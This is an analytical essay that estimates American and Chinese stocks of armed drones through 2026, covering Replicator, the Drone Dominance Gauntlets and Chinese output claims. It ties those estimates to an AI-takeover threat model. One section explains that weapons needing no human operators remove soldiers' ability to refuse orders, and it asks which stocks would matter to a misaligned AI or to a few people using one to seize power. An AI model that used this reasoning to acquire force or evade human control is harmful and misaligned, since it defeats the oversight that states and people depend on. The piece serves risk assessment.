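# How many autonomous weapons the great powers may hold through the 2030s, and how many would matter in an AI takeover

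## Deciding what to count

An uncrewed weapon is an armed aircraft, vessel or vehicle with no person on board. It may be steered by a pilot over a radio link or by its own software. For decades armed forces had few of them, mostly expensive aircraft that watched targets for hours and occasionally fired missiles at them. The war in Ukraine led to mass production. Russia and Ukraine both build small explosive drones by the million, and the United States and China are buying uncrewed weapons for wars in which they might need similar numbers.

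None of the great powers publishes a count of its autonomous weapons. The public figures are budget requests, contracts, and factory and battlefield claims, which measure different things. This makes it hard to estimate how many such weapons these countries may hold through the 2030s. It is even harder to estimate how many would change the outcome if an AI system, or a few people using one, tried to seize power. For that question, a million cheap drones that each need a pilot are very different from a thousand aircraft that fly themselves.

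### Classes of system

The widest useful category is uncrewed systems, which are military aircraft, vessels and vehicles with nobody on board, whether a person steers them remotely or software does. Most belong to one of five classes. Prices and ranges vary several-fold within each class, so the figures here are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Class | Typical price | Typical range | Service life |
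|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | $300 to $1,000 in Ukraine or Russia, often several thousand for American models | 5 to 20 km | One strike; perhaps one to two years in storage |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | $20,000 to $100,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 km | One strike; several years in storage |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | $5 million to $30 million or more | Hundreds to thousands of km | One to two decades, barring losses |
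| Uncrewed vessel | About $250,000 for an explosive boat, tens of millions for a ship | Hundreds to thousands of km | One strike for the boat, a decade or more for the ship |
| Ground robot | $10,000 to several hundred thousand | A few km to a few tens of km | Days or weeks at the front, years in peacetime |

A pilot flies a first-person-view (FPV) drone through its onboard camera. The drone usually carries an explosive charge and is not meant to return. Long-range one-way attack drones do a similar job at cruise-missile range. The best known is the propeller-driven Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. Loitering munitions such as the American Switchblade 600, which can circle while an operator looks for a target, fall between these two classes in range and cost far more than an FPV drone. Combat aircraft and the larger vessels are reusable. Ground robots mostly haul supplies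 and evacuate the wounded, though some carry machine guns or mines.

One $25 million aircraft costs as much as 50,000 FPV drones at $500 each. A total that combines the two mostly reflects the number of small drones, even when large aircraft account for most of the spending, so any headline figure means little unless it is split by class.

American officials also use the word "attritable" for a system cheap enough that a commander accepts losing it. The term became common with Replicator, a 2023 Pentagon initiative to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), officials meant to replace these systems with newer designs much sooner than they would replace traditional equipment. An attritable system may still survive many missions, unlike a one-way drone, which is destroyed in any mission that goes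 to plan.

### Who steers, and who picks the target

Most drones in service are remotely controlled. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike mission in which each drone has a pilot, another person monitors the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to strike. Hitting one target with one first-person-view (FPV) drone takes three to six people. If the radio link is cut, most such drones crash or drift off course.

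Jamming is the main reason for adding autonomy in the last seconds of flight. The operator picks a target on the screen, software locks on to it, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way even if the link drops. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 worked this way, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The quadcopters that Ukraine used against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 worked in roughly the same way, with operators still choosing the targets.

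Autonomy over a whole mission is a much bigger step, because the weapon finds and attacks a target that no person has chosen. Whether anyone has fielded this depends on how strictly it is defined. The Israeli Harpy could find and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, and Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous. The same article cites Ukrainian intelligence on Russia's V2U, a drone that reportedly selects and attacks targets with no operator involved. CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, yet elsewhere describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the difficulty is that CSIS's standard includes planning a route, navigating without GPS and choosing how to strike. Harpy needed none of these abilities, because it could home in on a radar transmitter's own signal.

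### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The version in force since January 2023, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons whose attacks an operator can watch and call off, which the directive calls "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else unaided, including tracking and identifying targets, timing the shot and homing in.

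So the test is who selects the target, and a drone that only steers its own final dive is semi-autonomous. The boundary is unclear, though. An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but all tanks of a given model are too broad a category to count as a specific group. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The definition does not settle whether an operator has still selected those targets if the drones hunt them down one by one.

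The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from that review. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or mines. A list of approvals would be a convenient way to count American autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

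The definition may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December. The department may have finished one without releasing it, but for now the 2023 wording is the one to use.

Its weakness for counting is that the label depends on intended use as well as hardware. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other Altius drones. According to Just Security, it could run a whole mission under supervision, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call on each target. The military therefore uses the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it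 could plausibly operate with more autonomy. The same article interprets current policy as authorising no offensive fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never explicitly said it deploys none. If that interpretation is right, the official American count of such weapons is zero, and nobody knows how many weapons have built-in autonomy that their operators choose not to use.

Elsewhere, officials use "autonomous" far more loosely. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts, including many drones that people will pilot remotely. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement that covers "unmanned capabilities" in general.

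A term between these extremes is useful for estimating stocks. Here, an autonomous system is an uncrewed system that can carry out at least one combat task, such as finding or striking a target, without a human steering it. This includes drones with terminal guidance and the basic Shahed, which flies to coordinates entered before launch. Under the directive, the Shahed would not be an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. It counts here because it needs no pilot and software can enter the coordinates too.

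CSIS argues that the decision to strike is moving out of the drone and into software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover that software. A count of airframes would miss this shift. If a program at headquarters picks the targets and flies the drones over their ordinary radio links, a fleet of simple drones becomes an autonomous force without any change to the drones, though it remains as easy to jam as before.

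### The stock rule

Most published drone figures are flows: the number that a country makes, receives or uses up in a month or a year. A stock is the number it holds on a given day. One line of bookkeeping connects them:

*next year's stock = this year's stock + deliveries − systems used − systems expired*

"Deliveries" means systems the country's own forces have received, excluding exports and gifts to allies. "Used" covers everything that leaves the stock through action or accident, including drones lost to jamming or training crashes. Reusable aircraft count as used only when they are lost. "Expired" covers systems still in stock but past their useful life because their batteries have degraded, the enemy now jams their radio band, or their software is too old for them to be worth flying.

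A hypothetical country at war starts the year with 100,000 FPV drones, and its factories deliver a million more. Its troops use 950,000, and 60,000 go out of date in storage. It ends the year with 90,000, enough for about five weeks at that rate of use. A newspaper could truthfully report that the country builds a million drones a year, but a reader who mistook that for the stockpile would overestimate it by a factor of eleven.

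If the war ends and nobody uses any drones, but the factories keep producing them at the same rate, the stock grows until as many drones go out of date each year as are built. If a drone stays useful for two years, the stock levels off at about two million, more than twenty times the wartime stock. If production then stops, the entire stock is out of date within two years.

In peacetime, useful life therefore matters as much as production, and outsiders know less about it than about any other input. T.S. Allen, a former director of Replicator's drone effort, told a panel recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that Ukrainians update software in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically takes months or years. If combat software changes at the Ukrainian pace, a drone stored for two years without updates may still work but be nearly useless against a current enemy.

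In wartime, the stock is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change it greatly. If the invented country's troops actually used a million drones, about 5 percent more than estimated, the closing stock would be 40,000 instead of 90,000. Real wartime figures are rarely accurate to within 5 percent (CSIS estimates that Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month), so a wartime stock estimated this way should have a wide range.

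### Why a takeover depends on stocks

In a takeover scenario, an AI system, or a few people using one, gains lasting control over a state or the world against the will of those who govern it. The AI may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and act for itself. Or a general, a president or a company's leadership may use AI to take power that nobody gave them.

Drones matter here because weapons that need no soldiers can be used without soldiers' consent. Anyone who wants to seize a country by arms, or hold it afterwards, has always needed thousands of people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse, desert, stall or warn the other side. When Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. The White House memorandum defines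 the chain of command as a succession of individuals, each of whom might refuse an order.

That argument only works for weapons that don't need people. An FPV drone with a crew of three to six needs, if anything, more people than a rifle does. Even a drone that picks its own targets needs somebody to charge it, arm it and put it on a launcher, at least until machines do that as well. So the weapons that matter in a takeover, possibly a small fraction of the total, are the ones that are armed, ready and controllable by software without a human operator's cooperation.

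Stocks matter more than production if a takeover is quick. A coup can be over in a weekend, so 80,000 drones that a factory will deliver next month would arrive too late to affect it. In a contest that lasts a year, output and the ability to replace losses would matter at least as much as the opening stock.

### Common counting errors

People often mistake capacity for output, the amount factories actually produce. Capacity is what they could produce with full order books and all the parts they need, and a shortage of money, motors or batteries can leave much of it idle. Manufacturers and ministers both have reasons to quote capacity, since it is the larger number.

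Orders and deliveries also get mixed up. Replicator was due to deliver thousands of systems by August 2025. Allen said at Brookings that month that the team had delivered hundreds by the time he left, with thousands more on contract, and he called this "mission accomplished". That may be fair if the goal is to build a drone industry, but under the stock rule only the hundreds count until the rest arrive.

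Consumer drones, most of which are made in China, belong in an estimate of what a country could build in an emergency rather than in a count of its weapons. People in Ukraine have turned hobby drones into weapons, but each conversion needs a charge, a fuze, usually a better radio, and someone trained to use the result. Military totals can also include unarmed drones, though this is a smaller problem. Replicator's purchases included the Ghost-X and the C-100, which Allen described as reconnaissance aircraft, alongside armed types such as the Switchblade 600.

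Counter-drone equipment is the easiest category to miscount because it is often funded under the same heading as attack drones. The Congressional Research Service explains that Replicator's second phase was about defeating small drones, so its budget can't be used to estimate how many attack drones the Pentagon owns. Radars, jammers and guns are easy to exclude. Interceptor drones are harder because they are uncrewed, cheap and built to be destroyed in use, and a factory's production total may well include them. They should be counted separately because drones designed to ram other drones add little to an attack on people or buildings, though a defender with enough of them could weaken such an attack.

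## Turning American purchase plans into delivered drones

An American purchase plan goes through several stages before it adds drones to the stockpile. An official announces a number, the Pentagon orders some of it, factories ship part of the order, and inspectors accept some of what arrives. Programs can be compared by their delivery ratio, which is the number of systems delivered by a deadline divided by the number promised for that deadline. Neither of the two big drone programs with usable public figures has come close to a ratio of 1.

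### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, launched Replicator in August 2023 and promised "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman 2026) is the fullest public account of what followed, but it is an insiders' account, since Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter.

They put the cost at about $1 billion, split roughly equally between fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (the American fiscal year begins in October). If "multiple thousands" meant 2,000 to 5,000 systems, each would have cost $200,000 to $500,000, including software. Even if the effort had fully succeeded, the resulting stock would have been small by Ukrainian standards.

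By June 2025 troops had received "hundreds" of systems, with thousands more on contract, according to a former military official quoted by Hicks and Sherman. Nobody has published exact figures for how many systems Replicator promised or delivered. If it promised 2,000, about the least that "multiple thousands" can mean, and "hundreds" means 200 to 900, then it had delivered 10 to 45 percent of the total two months before the deadline. If it promised 5,000, it had delivered 4 to 18 percent.

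Hicks and Sherman blame Congress's budget calendar for much of the strain. Replicator had no budget of its own at launch, and Senate appropriators had just refused to loosen the rules on starting projects mid-year. The team had to find money in existing budget lines or get permission to move it. This could work if Congress passed budgets roughly on time, but the 2024 budget arrived six months late, and for 2025 Congress passed only a year-long continuing resolution instead of a regular defence budget. Such a resolution largely freezes spending line by line, which makes it hard to fund anything new.

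According to Hicks and Sherman, lawmakers and executives complained to Politico in December 2023 that the plans were disorganized and confusing, and one executive said the initiative was PR spin until somebody could point to its funding. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had moved Replicator to a new group under Special Operations Command, partly because of delays. Hicks and Sherman reply that they kept quiet on purpose to deny China the details, and that Hicks approved the first batch of systems the same week the Politico article appeared. The first deliveries followed about five months later.

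Budget trouble can explain only part of the slippage. In January 2025, after more than a year of it, Hicks still said publicly that Replicator was on track, so either the late budgets had not yet done decisive damage or she was too optimistic. The 2025 freeze continued after she left office and may account for some of the slippage, but she and Sherman say they don't know whether Replicator met its goal on time or, if it didn't, why. They think it may have met the goal since.

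Besides the problems with Congress, they mention that American drone makers were not ready for mass production, because the Chinese company DJI had taken over most of the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts. The Pentagon's next program partly tests this explanation, since it already had funding and published how many drones it ordered.

### Drone Dominance, phase by phase

In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to equip every squad with small one-way attack drones by September 30, 2026, the end of the fiscal year. The Drone Dominance Program followed in December 2025, with about $1 billion to spend over two years. In each phase, called a Gauntlet, military operators fly companies' drones in trials, and the companies with the best scores get the largest orders.

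The Pentagon's first stated goal was about 340,000 drones. As of September 2026, the goal was more than 200,000 by 2027 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). The budget suggests that this is a cut, though officials may think of the lower number as a minimum. A billion dollars buys 340,000 drones only if they cost less than $3,000 each on average. At $5,000 each it buys 200,000, and the Pentagon expected to pay roughly that price in Gauntlet 1. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that the 11 winners of that phase would share orders for 30,000 drones worth up to $150 million.

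Those orders fell well short of 30,000. In early June they totaled 20,000 drones from ten companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones*. The third-placed company, Napatree, had no contract yet, but this explains only a small part of the gap, because the largest orders were for about 3,000 drones. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports, from the program's order tracker, that by August 25 the total had risen to 22,320 and Perennial Autonomy had replaced Napatree. The Pentagon had offered extra orders to companies that delivered early, and it may have held back some of the 30,000 for them. Neros, a Californian startup, won a bonus order for 2,000 drones in August.

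Deliveries also ran late. The Pentagon wanted half of the 20,000 drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Counting from the results in early March, the first 10,000 were due in late May. By early June, companies had shipped 2,960 drones, and the Pentagon had accepted 1,040 of them. The delivery ratio at the first deadline was therefore about 0.3, or 0.1 if only accepted drones count.

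On June 18, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had accepted a first batch of drones and that nearly 2,000 more had gone to the services. These are probably the same 2,960 drones reported earlier rather than new deliveries, since subtracting the 1,040 accepted from 2,960 leaves 1,920.

The newest full count is Roblin's from August 25, when companies had delivered 13,440 drones. That was 60 percent of the 22,320 on order and 45 percent of the 30,000 the Pentagon had announced. The final deadline had passed about a month earlier, so the share delivered on time must have been somewhat lower. Only three of the 11 companies had finished. Most of the others had delivered about half of their orders, and Perennial had delivered none under this contract, although it was selling drones directly to military units at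 the time.

The Pentagon had formally accepted even fewer drones. All the drones from three of the companies were still awaiting inspection, including 2,000 from one that had completed its order. If each of the other two had delivered about half of its order, the Pentagon had accepted at most about 9,000. Roblin could not tell whether inspectors had found faults or the paperwork was slow.

Roblin blames a shortage of parts. The US military cannot legally use Chinese components in these drones, and companies outside China do not make enough motors, batteries, sensors, chips and speed controllers. Russia and Ukraine build drones by the million largely because they can buy these parts cheaply from China. Pentagon officials knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade suppliers to expand, so they had reason to expect a slow start. Deliveries were also slow in an earlier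 Army purchase of FPV drones. By March 2026, only one of the three initial contractors, Neros, had completed its deliveries.

Late budgets therefore seem to explain only part of Replicator's delays. Drone Dominance had funding and simpler products, but its suppliers were still late. This doesn't show that shortages of the same motors and batteries delayed Replicator's much more expensive systems, but it suggests that on-time budgets alone would not have been enough.

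Gauntlet 2 took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, and the Pentagon announced the results in mid-September 2026. All 11 models in the long-distance trials reached 15 km, whereas only 24 percent of the drones in Gauntlet 1 had reached 10 km. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, according to Harper. The two public orders are for 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, as Terrill (2026) reported on October 1 in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. Together they make up a little over a third of the planned total.

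Officials describe the new drones as cheaper, but the Neros figures don't clearly support this. Terrill puts the company's orders across the competition at roughly $100 million, and its three known orders total 18,400 drones, or about $5,400 each. If the whole sum is for Gauntlet 2, as Neros's announcement appears to suggest, the price is above $7,000. Some of the money may pay for spares, control equipment or training, and the Neros drone now has terminal guidance. Other companies may also charge less. Still, $5,000 looks like a safer planning figure than the $3,000 required by the original goal.

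To reach 200,000, the Pentagon would have to order about 110,000 more drones in the remaining phases. Gauntlet 2.5, for drones that drop bombs, was due to begin in October. Gauntlet 3 should follow in spring 2027, and Terrill expects the competition to end that fall. If companies take as long to deliver the last orders as they did the first, many of those drones will arrive in 2028.

### The 25,000 systems sent to Central Command

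On November 4, 2026 the Pentagon announced a much larger number. Its office for unmanned systems had delivered over 25,000 systems that year to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, at a cost of about $782 million. A reader could easily take this to mean that the United States had sent 25,000 attack drones to the region. The announcement itself, which Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reproduces, has a breakdown:

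| Type | Number delivered in 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-drone systems | More than 24,000 | About 95% |
| One-way attack drones | More than 1,300 | About 5% |
| Surface and underwater vessels | More than 100 | Under 1% |

So about one system in 20 belongs in a count of expendable attack drones. The Pentagon gave no further detail on the counter-drone systems, which could be anything from sensors and jammers to interceptor drones. A few may be able to attack ground targets. The task force that supplied them also has a contract with Perennial worth up to $500 million, under which Roblin lists two kinds of attack drone as well as interceptors. This justifies raising the upper end of any estimate somewhat, but not counting all 24,000.

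The 1,300 attack drones are probably long-range, since the Pentagon describes their job as "precision deep-strike". They should therefore overlap little with the small drones from Drone Dominance. Central Command announced its first squadron of these attack drones, equipped with the LUCAS model, in December 2025. About three months later, American forces first fired American-made one-way attack drones in combat, against Iran, according to DroneXL. The number used since is not public, but probably fewer than 1,300 remain.

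### Plans that have not become orders

In November 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army aimed to buy at least a million drones within two to three years, and might then buy from half a million to several million a year. Hicks and Sherman cite this as a sign of how far ambitions have grown since Replicator.

A million drones is about 28,000 a month over three years, or 42,000 a month over two. Between early June and late August 2026, Drone Dominance received about 3,900 a month for all the services combined. The Army would have needed seven to eleven times that rate from the start, and the first year has already passed. At $5,000 each, a million drones would cost $5 billion, five times the Drone Dominance budget. Driscoll spoke of drones in general, which may include unarmed ones. Some of the Army's drones will also come through Drone Dominance, so adding a million to that program's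 200,000 would count some twice. Until orders on this scale appear, the Army's aim is no reason to raise an estimate of current stock.

The largest American plan specifies an amount of money rather than a number of drones. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator in 2025. About $1 billion of that was in the ordinary budget request. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority, which is why Breaking Defense (2026) described the plan as a bet. The budget analyst Todd Harrison pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that the reconciliation money was supposed to last five years. The plan was therefore closer to $12 billion than $55 billion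 for the first year, which would still have been a huge increase over Replicator's $1 billion over two years.

Congress has so far agreed to much less. None of its spending bills counted on reconciliation money, so Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) lists the group among the biggest losers. The House appropriators' bill gives it $1 billion, according to MeriTalk. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for the group, spread across the services. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion reconciliation bill is "not going to happen" but left open a smaller one, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026).

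If the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the ordinary request, the group would have $4 billion, about a third of what the Pentagon wanted for the first year. The House figure is less than a tenth of that request. These are committee figures, and the final law could differ. Even $1 billion in one year would equal Replicator's total cost over two years, so Congress is cutting the increase the Pentagon wanted, not the existing level of spending.

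These sums are hard to convert into a number of drones, because a billion dollars buys 200,000 FPV drones at $5,000 each or 20,000 long-range drones at $50,000 each, and some of the money will go to research and software. Very little of it could reach troops as finished drones by the end of 2026, because fiscal 2027 only began that October.

The Pentagon also plans to have its Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, in place by October 1, 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill would permit a "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command", apparently the same command. Although it would not add drones to the stock, the new headquarters could put more of them under a single chain of command, which would affect how many one person or one piece of software could direct.

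### The American stock at the end of 2026

The next table covers expendable attack drones. It leaves out counter-drone systems, vessels and reusable aircraft such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. The Replicator total, however, also includes some reconnaissance drones and other reusable systems.

| Program | Promised | Ordered | Delivered | Delivered as a share of promise |
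|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | "Multiple thousands" by August 2025 (announced August 2023) | Thousands (June 2025) | Hundreds (June 2025) | 10–45% if the promise was 2,000 |
| Drone Dominance, Gauntlet 1 | 30,000 (March 2026) | 20,000 (early June 2026); 22,320 (August 25) | 2,960 (early June 2026); 13,440 (August 25) | 45% in August; 60% of orders |
| Drone Dominance, Gauntlet 2 | About 60,000 (September 2026) | At least 22,000 (October 1, 2026) | No public count | Unknown |
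| Drone Dominance, all phases | About 340,000 (December 2025); more than 200,000 by 2027 (September 2026) | At least 44,320 | At least 13,440 (August 25, 2026) | 4% of the first goal; up to 7% of the second |
| One-way attack drones for Central Command | No public target | No public figure | More than 1,300 (November 4, 2026) | Unknown |
| Army's million-drone aim | At least 1 million by late 2027 or late 2028 (November 2025) | No separate figure | No separate figure | Unknown |

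The last Drone Dominance count came four months before the end of the year, so the year-end stock has to be projected. If deliveries continue at the summer's rate of 3,900 a month, the program will have received about 30,000 drones by December 31. Projecting from Gauntlet 1's deliveries gives a similar total. Its companies had shipped about 15 percent of their orders after three months and 60 percent after five and a half. If Gauntlet 2 follows the same path, about a quarter of its orders will have been delivered by the end of December. That is about 15,000 drones if the Pentagon has ordered all 60,000, or 5,500 if it has ordered only the 22,000 that are public. Adding about 21,000 from a nearly complete Gauntlet 1 brings the total to between 26,000 and 36,000.

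Here is how those deliveries combine with the other inputs, all rounded:

| Expendable attack drones, December 31, 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered from Gauntlet 1, including bonus orders | 17,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 |
| Delivered from Gauntlet 2 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 25,000 |
| Delivered through other programs | 2,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Used, lost or out of date | −5,000 | −5,000 | −4,000 |
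| **Stock** | **15,000** | **30,000** | **60,000** |

In the low case, the parts shortage persists and companies finish their old orders before starting new ones. The high case assumes that Gauntlet 2 has the same schedule as Gauntlet 1 and runs almost on time, which Gauntlet 1 did not.

The estimate for other programs is the weakest in the table. Its low figure is little more than Central Command's 1,300 drones plus the hundreds from Replicator. The high figure allows for the possibility that Replicator reached its goal, and for the Army's earlier FPV purchases and Perennial's direct sales, neither of which has a public total. The deduction for drones already used is also a judgment. Marines were already launching Neros drones near Okinawa in September, so training is probably using up some drones, in addition to those used in the war with Iran. Few of the drones are old enough to have expired.

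A fair estimate is about 30,000 expendable attack drones, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 15,000 to 60,000. At Ukraine's rate of use, 30,000 would last less than a week. Nearly all of the American drones are short-range. Probably between 1,000 and 3,000 are long-range, depending mostly on how many the military has fired at Iran and how many it has bought for other regions.

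## Estimating Chinese stocks from factory output and thin evidence

The American estimate is based on announced orders and counted deliveries. China publishes nothing comparable for its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so outsiders have to estimate its drone stocks from state media, trade shows, export statistics, procurement notices and footage of exercises, none of which gives the number of drones in storage.

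Factory output and evidence of training still allow a range to be estimated for China's stocks. Factory output sets a ceiling, because the PLA can't hold more drones than industry has built for it. Training gives a rough floor, because an army that buys attack drones in bulk normally teaches people to fly them, and some of that training appears on television. The ceiling and the floor are very far apart for China, so the estimate depends on how much weight each piece of evidence deserves.

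An estimate deserves more weight if its source could have known the number than if the source was guessing, and repeating an estimate doesn't confirm it. Estimates also deserve more weight the closer they come to measuring usable weapons. A count of delivered drones comes much closer than a figure for factory capacity.

### The order for almost a million drones

The best-known figure is that China would have almost a million new one-way attack drones by 2026. It comes from *China places massive order for kamikaze drones*, an article on the trade site Defence Blog that cites one unnamed representative of Poly Technologies, a state-owned company better known for exporting arms than for making drones. "We already have an order for almost a million drones for our government," the representative said, adding that Poly was turning down other clients to meet it.

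That quotation mentions neither attack drones nor a deadline; "kamikaze", "lightweight" and "by 2026" are the writer's words. They may reflect the rest of the conversation, but the article gives no drone type, price or document that would let anyone check. Sales representatives also have an incentive to overstate demand. The writer had asked about exports to Russia too, and citing a huge domestic order would be a convenient way to refuse.

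A repost on the Indonesian forum Kaskus, *Militer China Pesan 1 Juta Drone Kamikaze Dari Poly Technologies*, appears to date from December 24, 2024, so the claim has been around for about two years. It has become firmer in that time. The headline of Alpha Defense's *Threat Alarm* says China is acquiring "1 million Loitering Munitions", which drops the "almost" and specifies the type of drone. In October 2025 DroneXL (2025) wrote up a Bloomberg editorial on counter-drone defences. The article's opening summary said that China "reportedly" had ordered nearly a million drones, but its closing commentary said that China "is ordering a million kamikaze drones". All of these appear to go back to the same conversation, so they count as one piece of evidence.

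Totoro, Biscuits and AndrewS, in *Chinese MALE, HALE (and rotary, small, suicide) UAV/UCAV*, a thread on an enthusiasts' forum, did some arithmetic that helps judge whether the order is plausible. A million drones of the Shahed type would cost $15 billion even at an optimistic $15,000 each, and at five to a container they would fill 200,000 containers. A million FPV drones at $500 to $1,000 each would cost at most $1 billion and fit in ordinary warehouses. The posters are anonymous, but anyone can check these sums, and they suggest that a real order would be for small drones. One difficulty, also raised in the thread, is that Poly isn't known to make FPV drones.

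A contract notice, company accounts showing several hundred million dollars of new drone revenue, or footage of one model in brigades across the country would strongly support the claim. Refuting it is harder because an army can keep a warehouse secret, though it would have much more trouble hiding the thousands of people who would have to learn to use the drones. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, lists the signs to look for: frequent appearances of FPV drones in PLA publications and exercises, large-scale training of operators, and new FPV companies inside existing brigades.

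When ISW published that list in April 2026, it described the PLA's drone force as small and specialised, and judged that the PLA would still have to change its buying priorities considerably to produce drones on the Ukrainian scale. If Poly had been delivering for more than a year by then, analysts should have seen more evidence of it. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that the PLA has received close to a million attack drones from this order.

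### Cloud Shadow and the car factory

There is better evidence that China intends to mass-produce larger drones. On December 7, 2026, at the opening of the Zhuhai airshow, the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) showed two expendable jet drones, the Cloud Shadow-200 and the Cloud Shadow-500. They carry 50 and 100 kg respectively, according to RT en Español's *Hasta 100.000 drones al año* (2026). They cruise at half the speed of sound, roughly three times as fast as a propeller-driven Shahed. AVIC intends them to strike air defences and command posts, or to act as decoys that use up an enemy's interceptor missiles.

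*年产量数万架，由“孔明”指挥！“云影”无人机让对手“拦不起”* (Zhou, Chen and Yu, 2026), published by the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, gives the fullest account of how AVIC plans to build them. Aircraft makers usually machine many parts to fine tolerances, then drill thousands of holes and rivet the skin to a frame. For Cloud Shadow, a press stamps each thin metal part in one stroke, as it would a car door, and automated lasers weld the parts together. Engineers have divided the airframe into standard modules, so a moving line can assemble it continuously and AVIC can add parallel lines.

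These methods suit a drone that flies once. A stamping die is expensive, but each part is very cheap if the factory needs tens of thousands. Much of the careful work on ordinary aircraft is done so that the airframe survives decades of take-offs and landings, which a single-use drone doesn't have to do.

The newspaper puts normal capacity at several tens of thousands a year, with more possible in an emergency. RT, citing the Chinese newspaper Global Times, gives 10,000 a year as the regular output and 100,000 as the maximum. Some of the difference may come from translation, since Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand. The same day, Akila News, an Indian regional outlet, reported in the headline of *ચીનની 'ડ્રોન ક્રાંતિ'* (2026) that China was preparing to make 100,000 suicide drones a year. The maximum was thus being reported as a plan in less than a day, whereas the Poly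 figure took months to be reported as firm.

Final assembly at these rates is plausible. Building 100,000 drones a year means finishing one about every five minutes around the clock, and a busy car line finishes a car about every minute. China could probably afford them too. AVIC has given no price, only a comparison with interceptors that cost millions of dollars, but long-range one-way drones typically cost $20,000 to $100,000 each. At that price, 100,000 would cost $2 billion to $10 billion, compared with an official Chinese defence budget of more than $250 billion.

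Engine supply is the bigger doubt. Every Cloud Shadow needs a small turbojet, a rocket booster for launch, a guidance unit and a payload, and stamping and welding don't speed up production of any of these. AVIC has simplified the turbojet, and RT reports an entirely Chinese supply chain that uses car components, but neither account gives an output figure for the engines. Until one appears, 10,000 a year is a reasonable estimate of what the lines could soon deliver. Several tens of thousands is possible, and the claim of 100,000 is about output in an emergency.

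None of this adds much to the current stock. In Zhou and colleagues' article, the head of the development team describes low-cost expendable drones as moving from technical trials towards large-scale fielding. AVIC may have built some in secret before the show, but capacity it announced in December 2026 can't have supplied many drones by then.

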